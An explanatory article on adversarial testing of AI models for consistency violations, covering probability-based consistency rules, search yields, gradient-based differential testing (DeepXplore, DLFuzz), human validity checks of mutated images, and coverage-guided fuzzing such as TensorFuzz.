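# Adversarial search for consistency violations in AI models

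## What is a consistency violation, and why search for one?

Adversarial search for consistency violations finds errors in an AI model without requiring the tester to know the right answers. The tester asks the model several related questions and compares the replies. Suppose the model gives a football team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of getting through its group stage. The team can't win without getting through the group stage, so at least one of the figures is wrong, and the tester can tell this before the first match. Replies that conflict in this way are a consistency violation. Strong models produce few violations on ordinary questions, so testers use algorithms to search for questions that produce them. The search is adversarial because the algorithm chooses inputs to make the model fail.

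Most tests of AI models compare the model's answers with an answer key. Some questions, such as forecasts about 2035, have no key yet. For others, the key is only as reliable as the people who write it. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) gave AI agents 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics that would each typically take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 98% of them. After the final runs, an automated analysis of the answers showed that two of the questions had not fully specified their conventions, and the grading key allows for the different choices the agents made. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu et al., 2026) argues that people can no longer reliably write questions that are hard for the best models and have verified answers.

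### The rule and its breach

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, proposed a way round the missing key. They assume that every question has a correct answer, the ground truth, whether or not anyone knows it. Let f be the target model (the model under test) and x₁, x₂, … some inputs to it. A consistency rule joins two conditions that a person can check: P, on the inputs, and Q, on the outputs. The tester chooses them so that whenever P holds of the inputs, Q must hold of their correct answers. The model is consistent with the rule if, for all inputs,

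P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

In the football example, P is the condition that the event in x₁ cannot happen unless the event in x₂ does, and Q is the condition that the first probability is no larger than the second. If P holds, the correct answers satisfy Q, so if the model's answers violate Q, at least one of them is wrong. This does not show which answer is wrong, and it depends on P actually holding. If a supposed paraphrase changes the meaning of a question, for example, two different answers may both be right. Software engineers call this technique metamorphic testing, and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies that combine it with language models.

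The simplest rules are invariances, which require a model's answer to stay the same when the question changes in a way that doesn't affect the truth. For example, a model's forecast of whether the Cavendish banana's share of world banana exports will fall below 50% by 2035 should not depend on how the question is worded. Monotonicity rules require answers to move in only one direction. The number of people who have ever climbed Everest cannot fall from one year to the next, so a model's forecast for a later year should not be lower than its forecast for an earlier one. Fluri and his co-authors applied the same idea to bail decisions. They made defendants' criminal records worse and found 78 cases out of 1,560 in which GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, went from refusing bail to granting it.

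A third family of rules comes from probability, and *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) lists several. The probabilities of an event and its negation must add up to 1. If A implies B, then A cannot be more likely than B, which is the football rule. The probability of A plus the probability of B must equal the probability of "A and B" plus the probability of "A or B".

No result can refute a forecast of 50%, so we need another sense in which one of two clashing forecasts must be wrong. The traditional answer is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the forecaster's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives a minimal example: a forecaster assigns 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative, buys a ticket on each at those prices, pays 1.10 and collects exactly 1. Similarly,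 the football forecaster buys for 0.50 a ticket worth 1 if the team wins, and sells for 0.40 a ticket worth 1 if the team survives the group, which leaves it down 0.10. The two payouts cancel if the team wins, but the forecaster owes another 1 if the team survives the group and then loses. It loses money in every case because no single set of probabilities could justify both prices.

A consistency rule determines only whether a set of answers breaks it. Testers usually also want a violation score, a number for how badly the answers break the rule. Fluri and colleagues used violation scores from 0 to 1 for forecasts. Each score applies to a question tuple, a group of logically related questions that the tester asks separately and checks together.

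| Rule | Question tuple | Violation score |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | A; not A | Gap between Pr(A) and 1 − Pr(not A) |
| Paraphrase | One event in several wordings | Largest gap between any two answers |
| Monotonicity | One growing quantity in successive years | (1 − ρ)/2, where the rank correlation ρ is 1 if the forecasts always rise and −1 if they always fall |
| Bayes' rule | A; B; A given B; B given A | Square root of the gap between Pr(A given B) × Pr(B) and Pr(B given A) × Pr(A) |

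For an invariance, the score also sets a minimum error. Two wordings of a question share one correct answer, so if the replies differ by d, at least one of them is off by d/2 or more. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested how far this extends to the law of total probability, Pr(X) = Σ Pr(z) Pr(X given z). The law computes the probability of X from the possible states z of some hidden factor, such as whether a news source is careful. Potash asked seven models for Pr(X) and for each probability on the right side. The true probabilities were known, and within every model, larger gaps between the two sides went with larger errors (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62). Potash points out that part of this correlation is arithmetic, for the same reason as the d/2 minimum.

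Asking the questions in separate chats matters because a model that can see its earlier answers can make the next one consistent with them. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for related forecasts, first in separate chats and then within one. In separate chats, the forecasts broke the rules of probability in more than half of the scenarios for almost every pairing of model and rule. Within one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, and to one scenario in 30 for the newer Gemma 4.

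Chance can also produce inconsistent answers, because language models sample their replies and may answer the same question differently when asked again. Fluri and colleagues took the median of several replies, and when they asked the identical question four times, randomness explained less than 20% of the strong paraphrase violations. Potash used three wordings of each question to separate noise from lasting disagreement. Two of the models, GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, had the same average gap of 0.26 in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), but the lasting part was 0.11 for GLM and 0.28 for Gemini. Averaging over repeated questions would therefore remove most of GLM's inconsistency but much less of Gemini's.

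### Why a violation proves more than a pass

One valid violation proves that the model has made an error, but passing any number of checks doesn't prove that it is free of errors. For example, a model that answers "50%" to every yes-or-no question satisfies negation, paraphrase, the football rule and Bayes' rule, but is useless as a forecaster. Marro and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in mathematics, where checking one alleged mistake in a 50-page proof is often manageable but certifying the whole proof may not be.

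Proving that a model never breaks a given rule is computationally hard. The proof would have to show that no permitted input leads to a forbidden output. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) concerns the basic form of this problem, which is to decide whether a given network can turn some valid input into an output of a specified kind. This problem is NP-complete even for networks with just one layer and one output, which means that no known method solves every case without the work growing explosively with the size of the network. This is a worst-case result, and particular small networks may still be tractable. For a large language model, testers look for counterexamples instead of a proof.

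### From a list of checks to a search

The obvious way to find violations is to write a list of question tuples once and run it on every model. Fluri and colleagues built a forecasting set of 380 questions in 1,220 variants. A fixed list allows fair comparisons because every model gets the same questions, and in 2023 it was also enough to expose many violations. GPT-4 scored above 0.2, the study's threshold for a strong violation, on 10.9% of negation pairs and 58.8% of Bayes tuples.

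Testing models on a list of questions now reveals less inconsistency. In Potash's tests of October 2026, the direct answers of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 differed from the rebuilt ones by an average of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points, with medians of 0.3 and 0.5. The rule differs from those used in 2023, so the figures are not exactly comparable, but a tester with a short list of ordinary questions would see little wrong with either model.

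A search uses the results of earlier tests to choose later ones. It has a space of possible inputs, a violation score to maximise, a way of proposing new candidates, and a budget, usually a limit on the number of queries. *Learning How to Search* (2021), on testing ordinary software, calls the score a fitness function and stresses that the quality of the result depends heavily on it.

A search for violations of the football rule might cover every team in every competition. The score is the model's probability that the team wins minus its probability that the team survives the group, so anything above zero is a violation. Suppose a random first batch scores −0.60, −0.45 and −0.08, all consistent. The algorithm keeps the last, a heavy favourite, and tries similar cases, such as other favourites, competitions with fewer knock-out rounds, and other wordings. It repeats this until a score passes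 zero or the budget runs out. The search works because the score ranks even consistent answers by how close they are to a violation. If they all scored zero, the algorithm could only guess which to keep.

### How long random sampling takes

The yield of a test method is the share of its tests that reveal a violation above a stated threshold. If random sampling has yield p and the tests are independent, finding the first violation takes 1/p tests on average, or 10,000 tests at a yield of 1 in 10,000. The chance of finding no violation in n tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which at that yield is still about 37% after 10,000 tests. A 95% chance of finding at least one violation requires roughly 30,000 tests. Each test is a tuple of questions, and a Bayes' rule test has four, so 30,000 of them require 120,000 questions.

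Yields that low do occur. In experiments by Fluri and colleagues, a chess engine crossed one of the higher thresholds in about 0.01% of tests of one rule. Language models have generally had higher yields, at least on hard questions. In 130 checks per model, Potash found gaps above 0.5 log-odds (the distance between 50% and about 62%) in 32 checks for the small Claude Haiku 5.5, 4 for Opus 5.5 and 2 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At those rates, finding one such gap would take an average of about 4, 33 and 65 tests, respectively. The estimates for the two stronger models are rough because they rest on so few gaps, and a stricter threshold would raise all three.

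The same arithmetic applies to any rare failure. To get exact reference samples of rare unwanted behaviour in language models, *PosteriorBench* (2026) drew 50 million responses to each of 20 prompts, a billion in all, from a model with only 0.8 billion parameters. Drawing that many from a large model would be prohibitively expensive.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared directed search with random testing on a simulated humanoid whose task was to stay standing. Random starting positions took a median of 110,000 episodes to produce a fall, while the directed search took 33. The finished agent fell so rarely that it provided almost no examples to learn from, so the researchers trained a predictor of failure on earlier versions of the agent, which fell more often, and tested the positions it rated most dangerous. The 33 episodes exclude the data used to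 train the predictor, which the researchers already had from training the agent. A tester without such data would have to collect it, but the search can still require fewer tests overall. For example, a search that uses 2,000 tests to learn where to look and then finds a violation in 1 of every 100 tests would find its first after about 2,100 tests instead of 10,000, and each further one would take about 100.

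The rate at which an adversarial search finds failures is not an estimate of how often the model fails in ordinary use. Uesato and colleagues treat finding a failure and estimating the failure rate as separate problems. To estimate the rate, they reweight each result by how likely its input is in ordinary use.

### What the tester can see

The kind of search a tester can run depends on their access to the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines black-box access as the ability to query a model and read its outputs, sometimes including its written reasoning. White-box access adds the model's internals, including its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer) and gradients, which show how a small change in one quantity would alter another. Grey-box access lies between the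 two and may include the probabilities the model assigns to each word. Black-box and white-box searches are named after the access they use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says outsiders have highly limited access to the internals of leading companies' models, so most testers can run only black-box searches on them. Anyone can run a white-box search on a model whose weights are free to download.

The main kinds of search differ in how they propose the next candidate. Gradient methods calculate which small change to an input would raise the violation score fastest. They need white-box access, and they suit images better than text because pixels, unlike words, can be changed by tiny amounts. Coverage-guided fuzzing repeatedly mutates inputs and keeps those that activate parts of the network that earlier tests did not. Evolutionary algorithms create new inputs from the highest-scoring earlier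 ones and need access only to the model's outputs. For text, testers increasingly use a second language model, the tester model, to propose candidates. Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation*, showed such a model the target's earlier answers and had it write new forecasting questions on which the target's probabilities were likely to be inconsistent.

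## How can gradients find inputs on which networks disagree?

An image classifier returns one label per picture, so a tester has no second answer to compare it with. Differential testing gives the same input to several systems built for the same task and treats disagreement as a sign of error. If one network labels a handwritten digit as a 3 and another labels it as a 5, at least one of them is wrong. Software engineers were already using this method on C compilers and PDF viewers when *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

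Networks rarely disagree on ordinary inputs. The three classifiers of digits in the DeepXplore experiments were right on 98.3% to 99.0% of test images, so no two of them could disagree on more than about 3%. A tester can start from an input on which the networks agree and use gradients to calculate how to change it until they disagree.

### How DeepXplore builds a disagreement

The search begins with a seed, an unlabelled input that all the networks put in the same class, c. DeepXplore picks one network at random as the dissenter. It then changes the input to lower the dissenter's confidence in c while keeping the other networks' confidence high. Write Fₖ(x) for the probability that network k gives to class c on input x, and Fⱼ(x) for the dissenter's. The program tries to increase

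Σ Fₖ(x) − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x) + λ₂ · fₙ(x),

where the sum runs over every network except the dissenter. The weight λ₁ sets how much the search cares about lowering the dissenter's confidence compared with preserving the others'. In the last term, fₙ(x) is the output of a neuron that no earlier test has activated. The program draws this neuron at random at each step, and λ₂ sets how strongly the search tries to activate it.

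The gradient of this expression shows, for every pixel, how fast the total would rise if that pixel's value rose. DeepXplore multiplies the gradient by a step size s, adds the result to the image and runs the networks again. This is the same calculus used to train a network, except that it adjusts the input instead of the weights. One calculation gives the gradient for all pixels, while estimating it by changing one value at a time would take about 150,000 queries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels.

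An unrestricted gradient step can turn a photograph into an image no camera could produce, so DeepXplore first alters the gradient to respect domain constraints. For images, Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of change: lightening or darkening the whole picture evenly, altering a single rectangle, and adding small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. For Android apps, the search may add entries to the manifest (the file that declares an app's permissions and components) but never remove any, so that the app keeps working.

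Work on a seed ends when the dissenter's label differs from the label that the other networks give. The program stores the input, records which neurons it activated and moves to the next seed. It goes round the seeds until the stored inputs reach a target level of neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that at least one input in the test set activates above a threshold t:

coverage(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / (number of neurons).

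If a picture of a red car pushes five of a network's eight neurons above zero, its neuron coverage is 5/8. Pei and colleagues modelled this measure on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a set of tests runs. Code coverage is nearly useless for neural networks because the same lines of code process every input. Ten random inputs ran 100% of the code for all 15 networks in the study, but activated at most 34% of any network's neurons when the activation threshold was 0.75.

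### A search with one variable

As a simple example, suppose the input x is a single number. The first network's confidence in class c is F₁(x) = σ(2 − x) and the dissenter's is F₂(x) = σ(2 − 3x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. With λ₁ = 1 and no coverage term, the search maximises F₁ − F₂.

At the seed, x = 0, both networks predict class c with confidence 0.88. The slopes of F₁ and F₂ there are −0.105 and −0.315, so the slope of F₁ − F₂ is +0.21. Raising x lowers both confidences, but the second network's falls three times as fast. With a step size of 4, x moves to 0.84, where F₁ is 0.76 and F₂ is 0.37. If there are only two classes, the first network still predicts c, but the second now predicts the other class.

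The step size matters because a large step can skip the region where the networks disagree. That region lies between x = 0.67, where F₂ crosses one half, and x = 2, where F₁ does. With s = 1 the search reaches it in three steps, but with s = 10 it jumps past it to x = 2.1, where both confidences are below one half and the networks agree on the other class. The crossing points are the networks' decision boundaries, and every disagreement a differential search finds lies between two of them.

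### What DeepXplore found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets: handwritten digits, photographs, road scenes for self-driving cars, PDF files and Android apps. The PDF and Android networks were malware detectors. All 15 networks are small or old by today's standards, and the digit classifiers had between 52 and 268 neurons.

From 2,000 seeds, the search found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements for each network. One driving network correctly steered left at a bend, but steered right, into the guardrail, when the picture was slightly darker. Adding manifest entries to a malicious app, including one for Bluetooth, made a detector label it harmless. Pei and colleagues report that the search found about one disagreement per second on average on a laptop. It was slower on the Android detectors, taking 7.65 seconds to find the first disagreement in the step-size trials.

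In test sets of equal size, the inputs also activated on average 34.4% more neurons than random test inputs and 33.2% more than adversarial examples, which are images altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. The search rewards activating more neurons, so this increase is expected and doesn't show that the coverage term improves the findings.

A separate experiment on handwritten digits tested that. The researchers ran the search three times with the coverage term (λ₂ = 1) and three times without it (λ₂ = 0), using 2,000 seeds each time. The term raised coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements by 10% to 14%, for example from 871 to 776. It increased "diversity" by 7% to 30%. Pei and colleagues argue that the added diversity is worth finding fewer disagreements, because many disagreements may be versions of the same fault. However,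 they measured diversity as the average distance between a finding and its own seed. A higher average shows that the search changed the images more, but two findings can both be far from their seeds and still expose the same fault. *Excitement Surfeited Turns to Errors* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2022) cites several later studies that found coverage a poor guide to errors.

The search becomes harder as the networks become more alike. Pei and colleagues trained variants of one digit classifier and counted the steps the search took to find each variant's first disagreement with the original, averaged over 100 seeds.

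| Difference from the original network | Average steps to first disagreement |
|---|---|
| 1 training image | None within 1,000 steps |
| 100 training images | 616 |
| 10,000 training images | 257 |
| 5 training epochs (passes through the data) | 454 |
| 40 training epochs | 210 |
| 1 filter per layer | 70 |
| 4 filters per layer | 19 |

*Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) recommends differential testing for comparing successive versions of a driving system, to catch behaviour that an update has made worse. Gradient search is less suited to this when the update is small, because it may need many steps to find the inputs the update affects. It may also miss them altogether, because each run explores only the neighbourhood of its seed.

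### DLFuzz: one network and its own mutant

DeepXplore needs at least two networks for the same task and access to the internals of all of them. *DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removes the need for a second network by comparing a network's answer on an image with its answer on a slightly altered copy, or mutant. This invariance rule assumes that a change too small for a person to see leaves the correct label the same.

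DLFuzz also follows a gradient. It adds up the network's confidence in the four classes ranked just below its original answer, subtracts its confidence in the original answer, and adds a weighted sum of the outputs of ten chosen neurons. Increasing this total pushes the image across the nearest decision boundaries while activating the neurons. Mutated images that raise coverage and stay within a small distance of the original become seeds for further mutation, so one image can yield several findings.

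Guo and colleagues compared DLFuzz with DeepXplore on six of the networks from the DeepXplore study, using 20 images for each. On average, DLFuzz produced 339% more findings with 90% smaller changes, and took 20% less time per finding. Its higher count partly reflects the programs' different stopping rules. DeepXplore moves on from an image after one disagreement, while DLFuzz can keep mutating the same image. On one digit network, DeepXplore reported 20 findings from its 20 images and DLFuzz reported 47.

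The two methods also depend on different assumptions. DLFuzz needs the mutant to have the same correct label as the original. DeepXplore compares networks on the same picture, so its changes can be large and visible. They can even turn a 5 into a 6, because the networks should still agree on the new digit. DeepXplore does need the picture to have a correct label.

### How often the altered images still make sense

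Guo and colleagues checked all 366 of DLFuzz's findings by eye and saw none that had changed identity. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) reports a more independent check, in which 220 people recruited online classified images from DLFuzz and DeepXplore. Two people classified each image and could also answer that it showed nothing of the right kind. The results below cover only images on which the two agreed. The researchers had adapted DeepXplore to search for errors in a single network but kept its ways of altering images.

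| Images | Program | Valid | Original label kept, among valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | DeepXplore | 81% | 92% |
| Handwritten digits | DLFuzz | 100% | 99% |
| House numbers | DeepXplore | 77% | 79% |
| House numbers | DLFuzz | 96% | 50% |
| Photographs | DeepXplore | 90% | 94% |
| Photographs | DLFuzz | 100% | 95% |

DLFuzz's results on handwritten digits and photographs agree with its developers' own check. On house numbers, the human judges no longer saw the original digit in half of its valid mutants, so the network may have been right to change its answer. These pictures are small and blurred, and the two judges disagreed on 27% of the ones DLFuzz produced. Only the "valid" column matters for DeepXplore in its original form, which uses several networks. Some of its failures occurred because its lighting constraint turned pictures almost completely white or black.

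Automatic checks can give very different results from human judges. *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models* (2021) trained a generative model on real digits and used it to reject images unlike them. It rejected more than 90% of the digits that DeepXplore had altered within a rectangle, and 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's on three of four networks. But in the 2022 study, a validator of this design agreed with the human judges on only 11% of DeepXplore's handwritten digits. Real images in that dataset have a perfectly black background, so the validator rejected many digits that people could read easily.

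As a remedy, the 2021 study also proposed adding the generative model's estimate of how realistic an image is to the objective that the gradient search increases. The search then looks for images that make networks disagree and also resemble the training data.

### Searching among realistic images

Later work builds the generative model into the search. A diffusion model creates an image by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. At each of these steps, a tester can use gradients to nudge the unfinished image in the direction that increases the disagreement between two classifiers, while the diffusion model keeps pulling it towards something realistic. *DiG-IN* (2023) used this kind of guidance to expose each classifier's biases by generating images that one classifier recognises confidently and another does not.

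In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradients to push images of handwritten digits towards being read as, say, a 3 by one network and a 7 by another. They then asked 246 people what they saw. The final set held 19,943 images with about six human answers each. People disagreed on more than half of the images. For about a fifth of the images, more than 20% of the answers were neither of the two target digits. The set also includes images designed to make a single network uncertain, so these shares don't apply exactly to two-network disagreements.

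These results weaken the inference that when two networks disagree, at least one is wrong. Differential testing assumes that the input has one correct label, but a shape halfway between a 3 and a 7 may not have one. If half of all readers see a 3 and half see a 7, two networks that disagree about it have done no worse than the readers. The search is likely to find such inputs because it looks between the networks' decision boundaries, which in well-trained networks tend to lie near where the classes really merge.

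A search can also fail in the opposite way, by producing images that look like nothing at all. *Controversial stimuli* (2019) started from random noise and followed the gradient of a disagreement score for two models. It argues that at least one model must be wrong about any image found this way. In a strict sense this holds even for a meaningless pattern, which is neither a 3 nor a 7. But most classifiers can't answer "neither", so a tester learns little from their labels for such a pattern about how they handle real digits.

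### Do people side with one of the networks?

In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested the inference on harder images and four stronger classifiers, which were trained to resist small adversarial changes. They report that earlier gradient searches on pairs of such models often produced images that people couldn't recognise. They therefore searched the outputs of an image generator, without using gradients.

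For each pair of classifiers, the researchers picked two classes, such as lion and race car, and looked for an image that the first classifier would confidently call a lion and the second a race car. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the 130 numbers that control the generator. In each round, it tested 22 candidates and shifted the next set towards the best ones. A run lasted up to 500 rounds, or 11,000 images. This takes many more evaluations than following a gradient, but it needs only the classifiers' output probabilities. The final set had 1,008 images, and ten people chose between the two classes for each image.

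People mostly agreed with one another. The majority view of the other nine judges predicted a person's answer 85% to 87% of the time. Each classifier matched people on 49% to 51% of the images designed to make it disagree with another. The average had to be near 50%, because when two classifiers assign different classes, a person's choice matches exactly one of them. People could still have favoured one classifier in a pair, but they didn't do so significantly in any of the six pairs. Even on images where all ten people agreed, each classifier's match rate stayed between 45% and 55%.

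So on most of these images, the disagreement exposed an error by human standards, but the tester could do no better than chance at guessing which classifier had made it. However, the judges had to pick one of the two classes, so their agreement doesn't prove that an image looked like either.

Using more networks can help settle which answer is right. Pei and colleagues assume that the majority of networks is more likely to be correct. Reznik and colleagues' results give this some support. Their four classifiers matched people on 65% to 72% of the images made to divide the other classifiers, which is better than chance but well below the agreement among people.

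*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) shows that searching for inputs can help tell models apart. Six models' predictions about which faces people would find similar overlapped on random sets of faces, but were clearly distinct on sets optimised to make the models disagree.

### Mistakes that networks share

If every network makes the same mistake, a differential search misses it because the networks agree. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this limit but consider it minor, because developers mostly build and train their networks independently.

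Data from Reznik and colleagues allow a rough test of whether classifiers make mistakes independently. They showed their 1,008 images to 17 classifiers that had played no part in the search, all from the same ranking of classifiers built to resist one kind of small change to ImageNet photographs. On average, these models agreed with an individual person on 67.3% of the images. Allowing for people's disagreements with one another, this corresponds to matching the majority view on about 73%. If the models departed from that view independently, two of them would agree on about 61% of the images (0.73² + 0.27²). Pairs actually agreed on 67.2%, so their mistakes overlapped more than chance would explain.

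The images were chosen to be divisive, so the overlap may be larger or smaller on ordinary photographs. Comparing more networks of the same kind will not remove any overlap that exists. DLFuzz can still catch some of these shared mistakes, because a network that misclassifies a mutant in the same way as the others may have classified the original correctly.

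## Does coverage-guided fuzzing find more errors than random mutation?

Coverage-guided fuzzing mutates inputs at random, keeps the mutants that make the system do something new, and mutates those again. Unlike gradient search, it doesn't need a score that rises smoothly as an input gets closer to causing a failure. In direct comparisons, it has found more errors than plain random mutation, by a wide margin on small image classifiers and a narrower one on language models. However, those comparisons don't establish that measuring coverage produces the gain.

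### Why ordinary fuzzers fail on networks

Coverage-guided fuzzers such as AFL and libFuzzer have found many serious bugs in ordinary programs. Suppose an image viewer crashes on files that declare a width of zero, but only after the file has passed three format checks. A random file almost never passes all three. A coverage-guided fuzzer keeps the first mutated file that passes one check, because it runs code no earlier file ran. The fuzzer then mutates that file until a new version passes the second check, and continues this way until it reaches the code that crashes.

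A neural network has few such steps because it runs nearly the same code on every input. Code coverage therefore stops rising after the first few inputs, so the fuzzer can't use it to choose between mutants.

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) records a network's activations instead of which code was executed. It keeps a mutated input if the network's activations on it are far from those on every input kept so far.

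### One pass of the loop

TensorFuzz starts with a corpus of at least one valid input. Its input chooser picks an entry to mutate and favours recent ones. At time t, the chance of picking an entry added at time tₖ is proportional to e^(tₖ − t), so an entry is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as one added one unit of time earlier. Choosing uniformly at random also worked, but more slowly.

The mutator then changes the chosen input. For images, it adds random noise to the pixels, and it can limit how far any pixel moves from its value in the original seed. For text, it deletes, inserts or replaces one random character.

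The program runs the network on the mutant and makes two separate checks. The objective function checks for the failure the tester wants to find, such as two networks giving different labels. If the mutant causes that failure, the program adds it to the list of findings. The coverage check compares the mutant's activation vector (the list of recorded activations) with the stored ones. If the nearest stored vector is more than a distance L away, the program adds the mutant to the corpus. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by recording only the network's final scores or the layer just before them, so a tester who receives a model's scores but not its internals could run a version of this search.

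Suppose a classifier distinguishes 3s from 5s, and the activation vector consists of its two scores. The tester wants an image that the classifier and a lower-precision copy of it label differently. L is 1, and the corpus contains one seed, a 3 with scores (2.0, 0.5).

| Mutant | Made from | Classifier's scores | Distance to nearest stored vector | Copy's label | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
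| 1 | Seed | (1.8, 0.9) | 0.45 | 3 | Discarded |
| 2 | Seed | (1.5, 1.4) | 1.03 | 3 | Joins the corpus |
| 3 | Mutant 2 | (1.32, 1.30) | 0.21 | 5 | Finding, but not kept for mutation |
| 4 | Seed | (2.7, −0.3) | 1.06 | 3 | Joins the corpus |

Mutant 2 is a useful step because its two scores are nearly equal, so a small rounding error can reverse them. Mutant 4 is a step in the wrong direction because the classifier is now more confident that the image is a 3. The coverage check keeps both because it measures only how far a vector is from the stored ones. A violation score based on the gap between the two scores would have kept mutant 2 and dropped mutant 4, so coverage is most useful where no such score exists.

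If L is very small, nearly every mutant counts as new and the search is close to random. If L is very large, nothing joins the corpus and the fuzzer only mutates its seeds.

### TensorFuzz against random search

Odena and Goodfellow compared the fuzzer with random search on three problems. The first was finding inputs that cause numerical errors, where a calculation returns "not a number" (NaN), as it does for zero divided by zero. They trained a classifier of handwritten digits with a deliberately unsafe formula. The classifier reached 98% accuracy, and no image in the dataset triggered an error. The fuzzer found an error in all ten of its runs, while random search found none in ten runs of 100,000 samples each. Gradients are little help here because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to being NaN.

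In the second experiment, Odena and Goodfellow searched for consistency violations. Developers often store a network's numbers with fewer bits to reduce the computing resources it needs, and the smaller copy should give the same answers. Odena and Goodfellow cut a digit classifier from 32 bits to 16. The two versions agreed on all 10,000 test images. The fuzzer then searched around individual test images, changing no pixel by more than 0.4, and found a disagreement for 70% of them. Random search found none with the same number of mutations. On the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1, 0.4 is a large change. Odena and Goodfellow argue that images this close to a real digit nearly always have a clear class, but they did not ask people to label them.

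The third target was a small language model that wrote imitation Shakespeare one character at a time, continuing an opening string supplied by the tester. The fuzzer looked for openings that made the model repeat a word many times or write one of ten forbidden words. In 24 hours, both the fuzzer and random search produced repetitions, but the fuzzer got the model to write six of the forbidden words and random search only one. This is weaker evidence than the other two results because each method had only one run.

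All three comparisons favour the fuzzer, but they may not isolate the effect of coverage. The paper describes its random search only briefly. If that search always mutated the original seeds, then unlike the fuzzer, it could not build one mutation on another. This difference alone could explain much of the gap for errors that take several changes to reach. A stricter control would choose mutants to keep at random, at the same rate as the fuzzer, and mutate them again.

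### Finer measures of coverage

Basic neuron coverage, which DeepXplore introduced, records only whether each neuron has ever passed a threshold. Later measures use the range of values each neuron produced on the training data. *k-multisection coverage* divides that range into k equal sections and measures the share of sections that the tests reach. *Boundary coverage* measures the share of upper and lower boundaries that the tests pass. Suppose a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 in training, and four tests give it the values 1, 3, 3.5 and 12. With k = 5, the tests reach two of its five sections. They also pass its upper boundary but not its lower one, so its boundary coverage is one half. With a threshold of 0, basic neuron coverage would have counted this neuron as covered after the first test.

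Other measures are based on combinations of neurons. For example, one checks whether changing the sign of one neuron changes the sign of a neuron in the next layer. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) provides a tool that computes six coverage measures. Some combination measures are impractical for language models because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons in each combination.

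Yuan, Pang and Wang proposed a measure without thresholds or sections in 2023. For every pair of neurons in a layer, it computes the covariance of their outputs over the test set, which shows how strongly the two vary together. A layer's score is the average size of these covariances, with each neuron's own variance included:

score(layer) = (1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(nᵢ, nⱼ)|,

where m is the number of neurons in the layer. The network's score is the sum over its layers.

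Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, show that this score can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron the values +10 and −10, its variance is 100. Adding two tests that give +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues had dealt with this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but that makes the result depend on the order of the tests. If the ±10 pair comes first, the program ignores the ±5 pair and the score stays at 100, whereas if the ±5 pair comes first, it keeps all four tests and the score ends at 62.5.

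The effect also appears on real networks. Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test images 20 times and found that the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. They also found that the last layer contributed more than 89% of the total, so the score reflects little of the rest of the network. These flaws matter most to a tester deciding when to stop testing. Kim and colleagues accept that the measure may still be useful for guiding a search, and they don't object to Yuan and colleagues' experiment, which used it that way.

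### Does higher coverage go with more errors?

A coverage measure cannot guide a search once the tests have covered everything. Odena and Goodfellow cite a result by Sun, Huang and Kroening in which 25 random images activated close to 100% of a digit classifier's neurons. Pei and colleagues report that all 10,000 images in the same test set activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in their three classifiers. Both results can be right, because coverage depends on the network and on the activation threshold, which the tester chooses. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which coverage of a six-neuron network is 67% at a threshold of 0 and 17% at a threshold of 0.75.

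Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether raising neuron coverage helps find errors. They took two gradient attacks, which are standard methods of making adversarial examples, and added a term that spreads activity over more neurons. By varying the strength of this term and other settings, they produced 2,095 test sets for eight networks, with more than 200,000 images in all. Of 64 correlations between coverage and the attacks' success, only 2 were strongly positive and 33 were negative. Higher coverage also tended to go with less natural images, as 44 of 64 correlations between coverage and naturalness were negative. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal of a search, though they do not conclude that it is useless.

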